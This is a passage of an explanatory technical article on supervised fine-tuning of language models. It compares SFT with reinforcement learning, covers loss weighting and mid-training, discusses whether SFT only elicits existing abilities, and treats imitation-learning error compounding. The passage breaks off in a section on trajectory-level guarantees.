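# Supervised fine-tuning in language-model post-training: between next-token prediction and whole-response reward

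## The three training signals and how they differ

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model on example responses. Developers collect prompts, pair each one with a response worth imitating, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. SFT is part of post-training, which turns a model into a usable assistant after its initial, general training. The other main part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own responses, a grader assigns each a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. SFT uses the same loss as the initial training, where the aim is to predict text one piece at a time, but it shares RL's purpose of producing responses that are good as a whole.

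### Tokens and pre-training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a digit, a comma. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To produce a response, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

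$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ comes from RL, where it denotes a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the current state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (Zhao, Wang et al., *Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2026).

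Pre-training, the long first stage, adjusts $\theta$ over an enormous body of text so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a token at probability 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01.

The resulting model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pre-trained model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

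### What the SFT loss adds up to

SFT keeps the loss and changes the text. The training data are now demonstrations, prompts paired with responses that a person or another model has written. Implementations usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict what users ask. For a demonstration with response $y^*$, the loss, as *SED-SFT* (2026) and most other papers write it, is

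$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The second equality holds because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and it means that lowering the sum of the token losses is equivalent to raising the probability of the complete response. For example, if the model gives the four tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.072, so the model would write exactly this response about 7 times in 100. The token losses are 0.69, 1.61, 0.11 and 0.22, and they sum to 2.63, which is $-\ln 0.072$.

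This matters because people often describe SFT as a per-token method and RL as a response-level one, which could lead readers to conclude wrongly that SFT ignores the response as a whole. Lambert uses this description too, and it is a fair account of how the signal arrives.

(A small complication: many implementations average over tokens where the formula above sums. The version in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, divides by the length of the response, which would turn 2.63 into 0.66. For a single response that only changes the scale. Across a dataset it gives a token in a short response more weight than a token in a long one.)

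The third factor in the product, 0.9, is the model's probability for the third token given the demonstration's first two tokens. The model would have generated that second token itself only one time in five, and after a different one it might have continued very differently. SFT doesn't train on those other continuations, because at every position it conditions the model on the demonstration's own earlier tokens, a practice known as teacher forcing. Teacher forcing is fast because the whole demonstration is available in advance, so one pass through the model scores every position. Even methods that add other losses tend to keep it. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning*, a 2026 method for making a model reason alike across languages, computes its extra loss from the same teacher-forced pass. The drawback of teacher forcing is that in use the model has to continue from its own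 tokens, and early mistakes can then lead to later ones.

### Rewards and the policy gradient

RL starts from a number. The reward $r(x, y)$ might be 1 if a program finds the right final answer in the response and 0 if it doesn't, or it might be a score from a separate model that has learned people's preferences. The aim is to raise the average reward of what the model writes:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x, y) \right]$$

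The subscript indicates that this average runs over responses the model itself generates, rather than over a fixed dataset as in SFT. Changing $\theta$ therefore changes which responses the model samples.

That looks like an obstacle, because nobody can differentiate a checker that returns 0 or 1. The way round it is an identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Write the average as a sum over all possible responses, apply the identity, and the gradient becomes

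$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

This is the policy gradient. The reward does not have to be differentiable, because it appears only as a multiplier. In practice, one samples responses, grades them, and takes a step that raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward.

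Raw rewards make the gradient estimate noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline from them. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than some reference level. A response below the baseline has a negative advantage, and the step lowers its probability. Subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient, because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own samples is zero. For the same reason, if a model trains on its own fresh samples without rewards, the updates cancel on average, so it can learn from its own text only through differences in reward.

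Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, gets its baseline cheaply. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, grades them all, and sets

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. *RePO* (2025) tries to address this limitation by reusing older samples.

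Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to rare successes. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 responses per question. With right-or-wrong rewards, if only one of the 64 were correct, it would get an advantage of 7.9, but if 32 were correct, each would get 1. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.98 and 0.5. Lambert describes the disagreement over whether this is a bias to remove or a useful emphasis on hard problems, and some variants drop the division.

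Two further parts of the GRPO formula keep the model from moving too far. One is a cap on how much the update can gain from changing a token's probability relative to the model that did the sampling. The other is a penalty for distance from a frozen reference model, and its measure is the KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

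KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. If $p$ splits evenly between two options and $q$ splits them 0.9 to 0.1, then $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is 0.51 and $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is 0.37. The RL penalty puts the model in training first, so it averages over the model's own text and penalises the model for writing what the reference would not write. SFT puts the data first. Minimising the average loss on demonstrations amounts to minimising $\text{KL}(\text{data} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, since the two differ only by the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. This order penalises the model for failing to cover something in the data.

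### The same gradient with a different multiplier

Because the log-probability of a response splits into token terms, the updates for one response line up almost symbol for symbol:

$$\text{SFT:} \quad \sum_{t} 1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}), \qquad y^* \text{ from the dataset}$$

$$\text{RL:} \quad \sum_{t} A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \text{ from the model}$$

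With one reward per response, the advantage $A$ is the same for every token in it, so the decisive step of a proof and the comma after it get the same multiplier. *DeepSeekMath* has a table comparing post-training methods by this multiplier, which it calls the "gradient coefficient". For SFT the coefficient is 1. For GRPO it is the advantage plus a token-dependent correction from the KL penalty, though many recent recipes for reasoning models switch that penalty off. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewrites SFT as RL with an unusual reward.

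Even with a multiplier of 1 on every token, SFT pushes some tokens' scores more than others. The model turns raw scores into probabilities, and the push on the correct token's score is one minus its current probability. In the four-token example, the token at 0.2 gets a push of 0.8 and the token at 0.9 gets a push of 0.1. SFT therefore pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. This causes problems because those tokens are not necessarily the most important ones.

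### A paraphrase and a wrong digit

For the question "How much do three pens cost at 3 euros each?", a demonstration could be "Three pens at 3 euros each cost 9 euros." If we count this as ten tokens, only one of them, the 9, determines the answer.

Suppose model A gets the answer right but usually words it differently from the demonstration, as in "Altogether you pay 9 euros." It gives the demonstration's 9 a probability of 0.99 and each of the nine other tokens 0.3, for a loss of 10.85. Model B gives each of those nine tokens 0.95 but the 9 only 0.1, and would usually write 8 instead. Its loss is 2.76.

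B has a much lower SFT loss than A. But if A gets the sum right as reliably in its own wordings as in the reference wording, a checker would give it a reward of 1 nearly every time and give B a reward of 0 nine times in ten. The rankings differ because a harmless paraphrase raises the loss on many tokens without affecting the reward, while a wrong digit raises the loss on only one token but reduces the reward to 0.

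Suppose B instead puts probability 0.95 on the 9 and 0.1 on the word "each". The loss is still exactly 2.76, because it doesn't depend on which of the two tokens gets the low probability, but the reward is now close to 1.

SFT does fit whole responses, so its problem is narrower than the usual complaint about next-token prediction. It has no measure of how good a response is, including the responses the model would write in place of the demonstration. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early example of RL on human preferences, gave this as a reason for moving beyond imitation, since maximising likelihood treats making up a fact no differently from picking another synonym.

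When a model chooses among candidate answers and training uses one of them as the reference, a gradient step on the SFT loss lowers the score of every other candidate, valid or not, by an amount proportional to its current probability. *Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) gives a short proof. For example, if the reference has probability 0.3, a valid alternative 0.5 and a wrong answer 0.2, the step lowers the valid alternative's score two and a half times as much as the wrong answer's.

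The proof assumes that each candidate's score can change independently. In a real model the candidates share parameters, so training on one correct phrasing may well raise the probability of another. The SFT objective is also an average over a dataset, so if the demonstrations contain many phrasings of good answers and few errors, the best fit spreads its probability over those phrasings and gives little to errors. This holds in the limit of many responses per prompt, but most datasets have only one, so the model must learn from other prompts which variations are harmless.

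*ProFit* (2026), a method that trains only on selected tokens, includes a test of whether collecting more responses per prompt helps. With three reference answers instead of one, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, went from 34.1% to 33.5%. The difference is about one question, which suggests that the extra references didn't help on this benchmark, but not that they did harm.

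In the pens example, RL instead gives "Altogether you pay 9 euros" the same reward as the demonstration's wording, and gives the same sentence with an 8 no reward. The reward doesn't identify which token was wrong, so an update on a single failed sample lowers the probability of "Altogether" as well as that of the 8. RL needs many samples to isolate the error, which a reader of the demonstration could see at once. Across a group of samples, "Altogether" appears in both right and wrong responses, so the changes to its probability largely cancel, while the 8 appears only in wrong ones, so its probability falls.

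### Three differences

Comparisons of SFT with RL often conflate three separate matters, so readers can easily mistake a result that depends on one for a result about another.

One difference is whether the responses carry grades. In RL they do, and the grade can be negative, so the model also learns what to avoid. SFT treats every response in the dataset as equally right. Somebody chose those responses, and *DeepSeekMath* lists "human selection" as the reward function of SFT, but the model is never trained on the rejected candidates.

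The signals also differ in who wrote the text the model trains on. Training is on-policy when the current model wrote the text and off-policy when it came from elsewhere: a person, a stronger model, or an older version of the same model. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are superb but whose positions a novice rarely reaches, and on-policy RL to playing one's own games without a coach. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because RL systems often take a few training steps on a batch before sampling a new one, so the later steps use text from a slightly older version of the model.

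The remaining difference is whether credit attaches to each token or to the whole response. This difference does not appear in the multipliers, because both 1 and $A$ are constant along the response. Every token in a demonstration gives the model outside information about what belongs at that position, whereas the model generates the tokens in a sampled response itself, so the only outside information is the grade.

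Next-token training can provide many more bits of information per response than a right-or-wrong reward. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives an upper limit for next-token training equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size per token, or roughly 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per response, and a response can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Next-token training usually provides less than its upper limit because most tokens are easy to predict. The four-token response from earlier carries a total of 3.8 bits for the model in question.

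Some experimental evidence supports the RL side of the estimate. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested LoRA, a technique that freezes a model and trains a small add-on. One RL run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each, or about 320,000 bits at one bit per sample. The smallest possible add-on, with 3 million parameters, did as well as training the full model. In supervised training, small add-ons fell behind once the dataset became too large for their capacity. This does not make the supervised bits more valuable. In the pens example, most of them concern wording, while the single bit from the checker concerns the sum.

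| Signal | Are the responses graded? | Whose text? | Where does credit attach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | No | Other people's (off-policy) | Each token |
| SFT | No | Other people's or another model's (off-policy) | Each token |
| RL with one reward per response | Yes | The model's own (on-policy) | The whole response |

These differences don't always occur together. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has a model write many answers, discards the wrong ones and runs ordinary SFT on the rest, so the model trains on its own text and grades are used only to filter it. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the response and a teacher model scores every token. Some RL algorithms train a second network to estimate a separate advantage for each token, and others reward each step of the reasoning.

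Pre-training and SFT, though, differ in the table only in who wrote the text. Both learn from outside text, without grades, and use the same loss at every token. SFT is distinguished by its choice of text, so anything it conveys about quality must come from that choice, which is made before training begins.

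## The view that supervised fine-tuning is more pre-training on better text

The simplest account of SFT is that it continues pre-training on better text. Developers keep the loss and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and replace the web pages with well-chosen answers. Lambert lists the settings that usually change, and the changes are modest. The Allen Institute for AI pre-trained its open model OLMo 2 with a peak learning rate, or step size, of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and fine-tuned it at $1 \times 10^{-5}$, thirty times lower, with smaller batches. Anyone giving a working model a last pass over a small specialised corpus, such as court judgments, would probably make much the same changes, and nobody would call that a new kind of learning.

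The small share of training text used in post-training also favours this view. *OLMoTrace* (2025) lists 4,575 billion tokens of pre-training text for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 1.6 billion for all of post-training, so post-training accounts for about one token in 2,900. If next-token prediction taught the model chemistry and Python over the first 99.9% of its training text, it presumably does the same sort of thing over the rest.

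### Templates and masks

Web pages rarely come labelled with a user and an assistant, so developers write those roles into the text with a chat template. The template uses special tokens to mark where each message starts and ends, and puts the name of the role before the message. The roles are usually "user", "assistant" and "system", which is for background instructions. The result is one flat sequence of tokens. In use, a program supplies the conversation so far plus the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues until it produces the closing marker.

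A chat model is still continuing a document, in this case a transcript. To show how fine-tuning changes a model's output, Lambert suggests fine-tuning the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on a small set of human-written answers and printing its output every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred steps it answers concisely and stops.

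The other visible change is the mask that excludes prompt tokens from the SFT loss. Pre-training on the same transcript would include them. The mask's effect depends on the length of the prompts relative to the responses, which varies widely among the 1,000 training examples in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Examples from the how-to site wikiHow average 12 prompt tokens and 1,811 response tokens, so a mask changes almost nothing. Examples from Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, average 236 prompt tokens and 92 response tokens, so without a mask 72% of the tokens in the loss would come from the prompts.

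In conversations with several turns, developers can score every assistant turn or only the last. For agents, which call tools and read the results, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also masks whatever the tools return, so the model trains on its own turns and not on predicting, for instance, a compiler's error messages.

None of this does much damage to the view. A mask selects which text counts, and a template is a kind of formatting.

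### Long and short responses

Averaging the loss is more awkward in SFT than in pre-training, because the response is a natural unit and responses differ greatly in length. Pre-training packs documents into rows of fixed length, so developers have little reason to care where one document ends.

Take a batch with two responses, one of 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and one of 990 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. Averaging over tokens gives

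$$\frac{10 \times 2.0 + 990 \times 1.0}{1000} = 1.01$$

Averaging within each response and then across responses gives

$$\frac{2.0 + 1.0}{2} = 1.5$$

The choice of average also changes the gradients. Under the token average, cutting the long response's mean loss by 0.1 lowers the total loss by 0.099, while the same cut on the short response lowers it by 0.001, so the training signal comes almost entirely from the long response. Under the response average, either cut lowers the total by 0.05, and each token in the short response has 99 times the weight of a token in the long one. The token average therefore favours whatever takes many tokens, such as long reasoning or code, while the response average favours short, direct answers.

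Real datasets are uneven enough that it matters whether the loss gives equal weight to each example or to each response token. In the set that Zhou and colleagues used, wikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but, judging by average lengths, about 53% of the response tokens. Changing one line of code to weight examples equally instead of tokens would reduce wikiHow's share of the training signal from more than half to a fifth.

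*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an earlier model in the same family, says that a single stage of SFT markedly weakened the model on tasks with long inputs and short outputs. The developers then split SFT into two stages. The first averaged the loss over tokens to build up reasoning, and the second averaged it per conversation. This restored performance on the short-output tasks and kept the reasoning ability. The second stage also introduced longer training examples, so the change of average may not explain all of the recovery.

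*LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), a report on a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, warns that averaging over tokens lets long samples dominate, while averaging over samples encourages brevity. As a compromise, it weights each sample by the inverse square root of its number of scored tokens. Applied to summed token losses, that rule would give the 10-token response above about 9% of the weight, compared with 1% under the token average and 50% under the response average.

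The same choice arises in RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL post-training, describes how it can make two otherwise identical runs drift towards terse or rambling answers. Software bugs have also weakened the SFT baselines in some comparisons with RL.

Both averages still give equal weight to every token within a response. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) proposes sorting tokens into classes, such as answer, citation and prose, and balancing the loss between them. None of these weights can be worked out from pre-training, because they depend on what the responses are for.

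### The claim that SFT only brings out what is already there

People who see SFT as a small addition to pre-training often make the stronger claim that the model already has the abilities and SFT only brings them out. In the classic version, the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", Zhou and colleagues propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

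"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this view in 2023 by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a pre-trained model from Meta, on 1,000 examples (roughly 750,000 tokens), with no RL. On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. These results were impressive at the time, but the test mostly measured how much people liked chat answers. As Lambert objects, such gains do not always carry over to harder skills.

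Two papers from early 2025 applied the idea to competition mathematics. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on them for 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 26.7% (8 problems) to 50.0% (15 problems). It reached 56.7% when a program stopped the model from ending its reasoning early and appended "Wait".

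A model trained on all 59,000 examples solved just one more problem than one trained on the chosen 1,000, while one trained on 1,000 picked at random scored only 36.7%. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the chosen solutions correct. A model probably couldn't learn much new mathematics from a thousand solutions when nearly half are wrong, but it could certainly pick up the habit of working at length and checking itself. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability was present from pre-training and that fine-tuning "just activates it".

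*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples, 817 problems filtered from tens of millions. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on them raised its score on AIME24 from 16.5% to 57.1% and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, from 79.4% to 94.8%. (The starting score differs from the one in the other paper because *LIMO* averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem.) Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size with weaker pre-training in mathematics and code, reached only 10.0% on AIME24 after training on the same data. This is probably the best evidence for the claim, since the examples stayed fixed and the result depended heavily on what the model had already learned.

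But both papers started from "Instruct" models, which had already been through post-training. The latent ability may come partly from that earlier post-training, and the two Qwen generations may have been post-trained differently. Strong reasoning models also filtered the candidate problems and wrote many of the solutions, so the figure of 817 training examples doesn't reflect how much work went into producing them.

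### Evidence that SFT can add something

The claim that SFT is more pre-training is hard to reconcile with the claim that SFT adds no knowledge, because pre-training does add knowledge. If SFT uses the same loss and optimiser, it must be able to add knowledge too, and if it usually doesn't, the reason must be the amount and content of the text.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that NVIDIA gave the larger model a further 100 billion tokens of pre-training, a tenth of them in Indian languages. Scores on five benchmarks in those languages rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, and a score for translation out of English rose from 35.4 to 47.5. In separate runs on the smaller model, the average score rose with the Indian-language share, from 63.1 at 10% to 65.6 at 30%. The larger model's 10 billion Indian-language tokens are some 13,000 times the size of the 2023 dataset of 1,000 examples,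 so small SFT runs may fail to add new knowledge simply because they use too little text.

The content of the fine-tuning examples matters even when their number is the same. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares training on 1,000 general chat examples with training on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or questions that require combining several facts. Training on the task-specific examples worked far better. This counts against the idea that SFT teaches only a style of answering, although the task-specific examples may have drawn out a skill the model already had.

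It is harder to tell whether SFT lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per question from the original Qwen model and took the most common one, but this never matched the fine-tuned model's performance. However, taking the most common answer can miss a right answer that turns up only occasionally. The pass@k comparisons used to study RL test this more directly, because they count a problem as solved if any sample is right.

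They also list a model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, again without RL on that model, which reached 72.6% on AIME24. They leave open whether 1,000 examples could match it. The gap suggests that SFT could improve the model beyond a quick activation, but DeepSeek used a different teacher model, so the number of examples may not fully explain the gap.

Lambert accepts a version of the elicitation idea but rejects the word "superficial". Between two releases of OLMoE, a small open model, an update to post-training alone raised the average benchmark score from 35 to 48. Lambert now expects the idea to hold mainly for light post-training, and the largest companies' post-training is no longer light. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of compute at Anthropic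 and OpenAI fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from 5% to 55%. RL accounts for much of that rise, so it is better evidence about post-training in general than about SFT.

### Mid-training

If SFT is pre-training on better text, one would expect developers to start using that text earlier, and they have. Late in pre-training, they switch from broad web data to a smaller, curated mixture, usually while lowering the learning rate. This stage is called mid-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bridge between pre-training and post-training, and *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that instructions and question-answer pairs have become increasingly common in mid-training data.

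Sometimes the same data are used in both mid-training and SFT. The 100-billion-token mid-training mixture of *Olmo 3* (2025) contains 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3, a published SFT dataset, as well as several collections of reasoning traces. For comparison, all of post-training for Olmo 3's predecessor, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, used 1.6 billion tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026) goes further and builds its mid-training data from public post-training and reasoning datasets, already formatted with the model's chat template.

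Lambert, asked in *Q&A 3* how much SFT data a larger model needs, remarks that mid-training and SFT are now "almost indistinguishable in some ways", since both introduce the reasoning behaviour that RL later builds on. Larger models seem to need less SFT data, but the amount is hard to interpret if an earlier stage has already supplied some of the same material.

NVIDIA's developers still found the distinction between SFT and pre-training useful. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, they explain that very long SFT can reduce what a model later gains from RL, so they added a mid-training run of 65 billion tokens, about three quarters of them software-engineering data. Most of the run was ordinary material without chat templates, such as code repositories and bug reports, and 10% was records of agents at work.

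To measure the effect, they ran the same SFT on the model with and without the mid-training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the model scored 71.9% with mid-training and 71.3% without it under their usual harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands), a difference within the noise. Under five other harnesses, the mid-trained model scored 8.6 points higher on average. The SFT in this test used 33 billion tokens, so SFT is not always a short final step.

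### What the view leaves out

The view explains why developers can move a dataset from one stage to another, and why a model with richer pre-training benefits more from the same examples. It explains less well why some SFT data make a model worse. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned their Qwen model on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a large public collection, and its average over ten benchmarks fell from 49.9% to 32.3%. They blame uncurated reasoning in the solutions. The same solutions would probably not have done such harm as a modest addition to a pre-training corpus.

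A likely reason is where the text appears in the template. In pre-training, a hurried solution is one of many kinds of text, and the model can learn from it without adopting it as its usual way of answering. In SFT, the same solution follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model learns that this is how the assistant responds.

Developers can't tell from the loss that this is happening. In pre-training, loss on unseen text is a standard measure of progress. But Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity, the exponential of the average token loss, did not track the quality of their model's answers, and they chose which version to keep by looking at its responses to 50 prompts. They were judging the model on text it generated itself, which the view of SFT as more pre-training does little to explain.

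## The view that supervised fine-tuning is imitation and inherits its errors

A model can have a low loss on other people's answers and still write poor answers of its own. Engineers who train machines to drive by copying human drivers have long had the same problem. Their field is imitation learning, the study of how to learn a task from an expert's demonstrations without a reward. SFT fits that description, so the field's results on how errors build up apply to it.

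### Behaviour cloning and exposure bias

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. It records the states an expert passes through and the action the expert takes in each, then trains a policy to predict the action from the state. For a driver, the state might be the view of the road and the action a turn of the wheel. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Arora, El Asri and colleagues show in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) that behaviour cloning on text with the cross-entropy loss is the same as SFT with teacher forcing.

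Behaviour cloning treats recorded states as ordinary training examples, but a policy's own actions determine which states it reaches next. A careful driver's recordings show mostly the middle of the lane and almost never the edge of the road. If a policy trained on them drifts a little, it reaches the edge, where it has had almost no training and may steer worse.

Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias in language models, where it comes from teacher forcing. During training, the model continues the expert's prefixes (the text before each token), but when it generates a response, it has to continue its own. If it answers the earlier question about pens with "3 × 3 = 8", it has to continue from a wrong product, and a dataset of correct answers contains no examples of that.

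### How the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the total penalty from these errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. To derive the bound, suppose a task has $H$ steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the learner's action at step $t$ differs from the expert's, measured on states the expert reaches, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over the steps.

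Until the learner first deviates, it visits only states that the expert would visit. The probability that its first deviation comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$. After that the training error tells us nothing, so assume the worst: the learner pays the full cost of 1 at that step and at every later one, which makes $H - t + 1$ steps. The extra cost compared with the expert is then

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t\,(H - t + 1) \;\le\; H \sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t \;=\; eH^2$$

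If each error added a penalty only on the step where it occurred, the total penalty would be $eH$. With $e = 0.001$ and $H = 1{,}000$, that is 1, while the worst case is 1,000, the maximum possible over 1,000 steps.

A learner can reach this worst case. If it always gets the first action wrong and would make no other mistake on the expert's states, its average error is 0.001, but it leaves the expert's path at once and may never return. A more typical learner would have an error rate of 0.001 at every step, and if it never recovered from a mistake, its expected cost would be about 368, still far more than 1.

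### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The learner then performs the task itself, and for each state the learner reaches, the expert supplies the action it would have taken. DAgger adds these state-action pairs to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle.

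The extra cost is now about $u\,e\,H$, where $e$ is the error on states the learners visited and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs at most five costly steps to recover, $u$ is about 5, and the extra cost in the 1,000-step example is about 5. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

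Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Training a behaviour-cloned policy on more laps of human driving didn't reduce falls, since the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings contained no examples of getting free.

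They also tried reading handwritten words one letter at a time, a task closer to language modelling. Character accuracy was 83.6% with behaviour cloning and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain was small, probably because only a small part of the policy's input, the previous letter, came from its own output. When a language model generates text, its input soon consists largely of its own output.

DAgger takes a lot of human labor for text, because someone would have to read thousands of half-written answers and supply the next token for each. On-policy distillation, a descendant of DAgger, uses a teacher model instead.

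### The argument from 0.999 to the power 1,000

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, gives a popular version of the compounding argument. If each token has probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.001$, this probability is 0.37 for 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 for 10,000. LeCun concludes that language models that write one token after another are "doomed" without a major redesign.

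The arithmetic of the error-compounding argument is right, but it assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*).

The last assumption is the weakest, and whether it holds depends on what counts as an error. If an error is any token the expert would not have written, errors are common but mostly harmless. "Altogether you pay 9 euros" departs from the reference answer at its first word and is still correct. Errors could instead be defined as tokens after which no correct answer is possible. These can't be repaired, by definition, but they are much rarer. A model that has written "3 × 3 = 8" can still add "no, that's 9". So an error rate measured by comparing the model's tokens with an expert's doesn't belong in the formula.

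A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes a similar point about written reasoning. A model can reach a wrong intermediate answer and then correct it, so the probability of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

Even a modest ability to recover greatly reduces the time a model spends off course. Suppose that at each step a model on course has a 0.001 probability of leaving it, and a model off course has a 0.1 probability of returning. Over 1,000 steps, the model spends about 10 steps off course on average, compared with 368 if it never returns. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes a slightly more complex case, in which an unrepaired error can also become a permanent failure, and finds that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate.

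The formula also implies that models can complete much longer tasks if error rates keep falling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate drops to one half. The limit is 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy per step and 6,931 steps at 99.99%.

### A guarantee for the whole trajectory

Recovery is one reason errors need not compound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives another that doesn't depend on recovery. It shows that, under certain conditions, behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss (the cross-entropy loss used in SFT) has a guarantee that does not get worse with length.

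Because the SFT loss covers the whole response, minimising it is maximum-likelihood estimation of a distribution over complete trajectories, and standard theory says how fast that estimate improves. Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error with the squared Hellinger distance, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over responses is

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2$$

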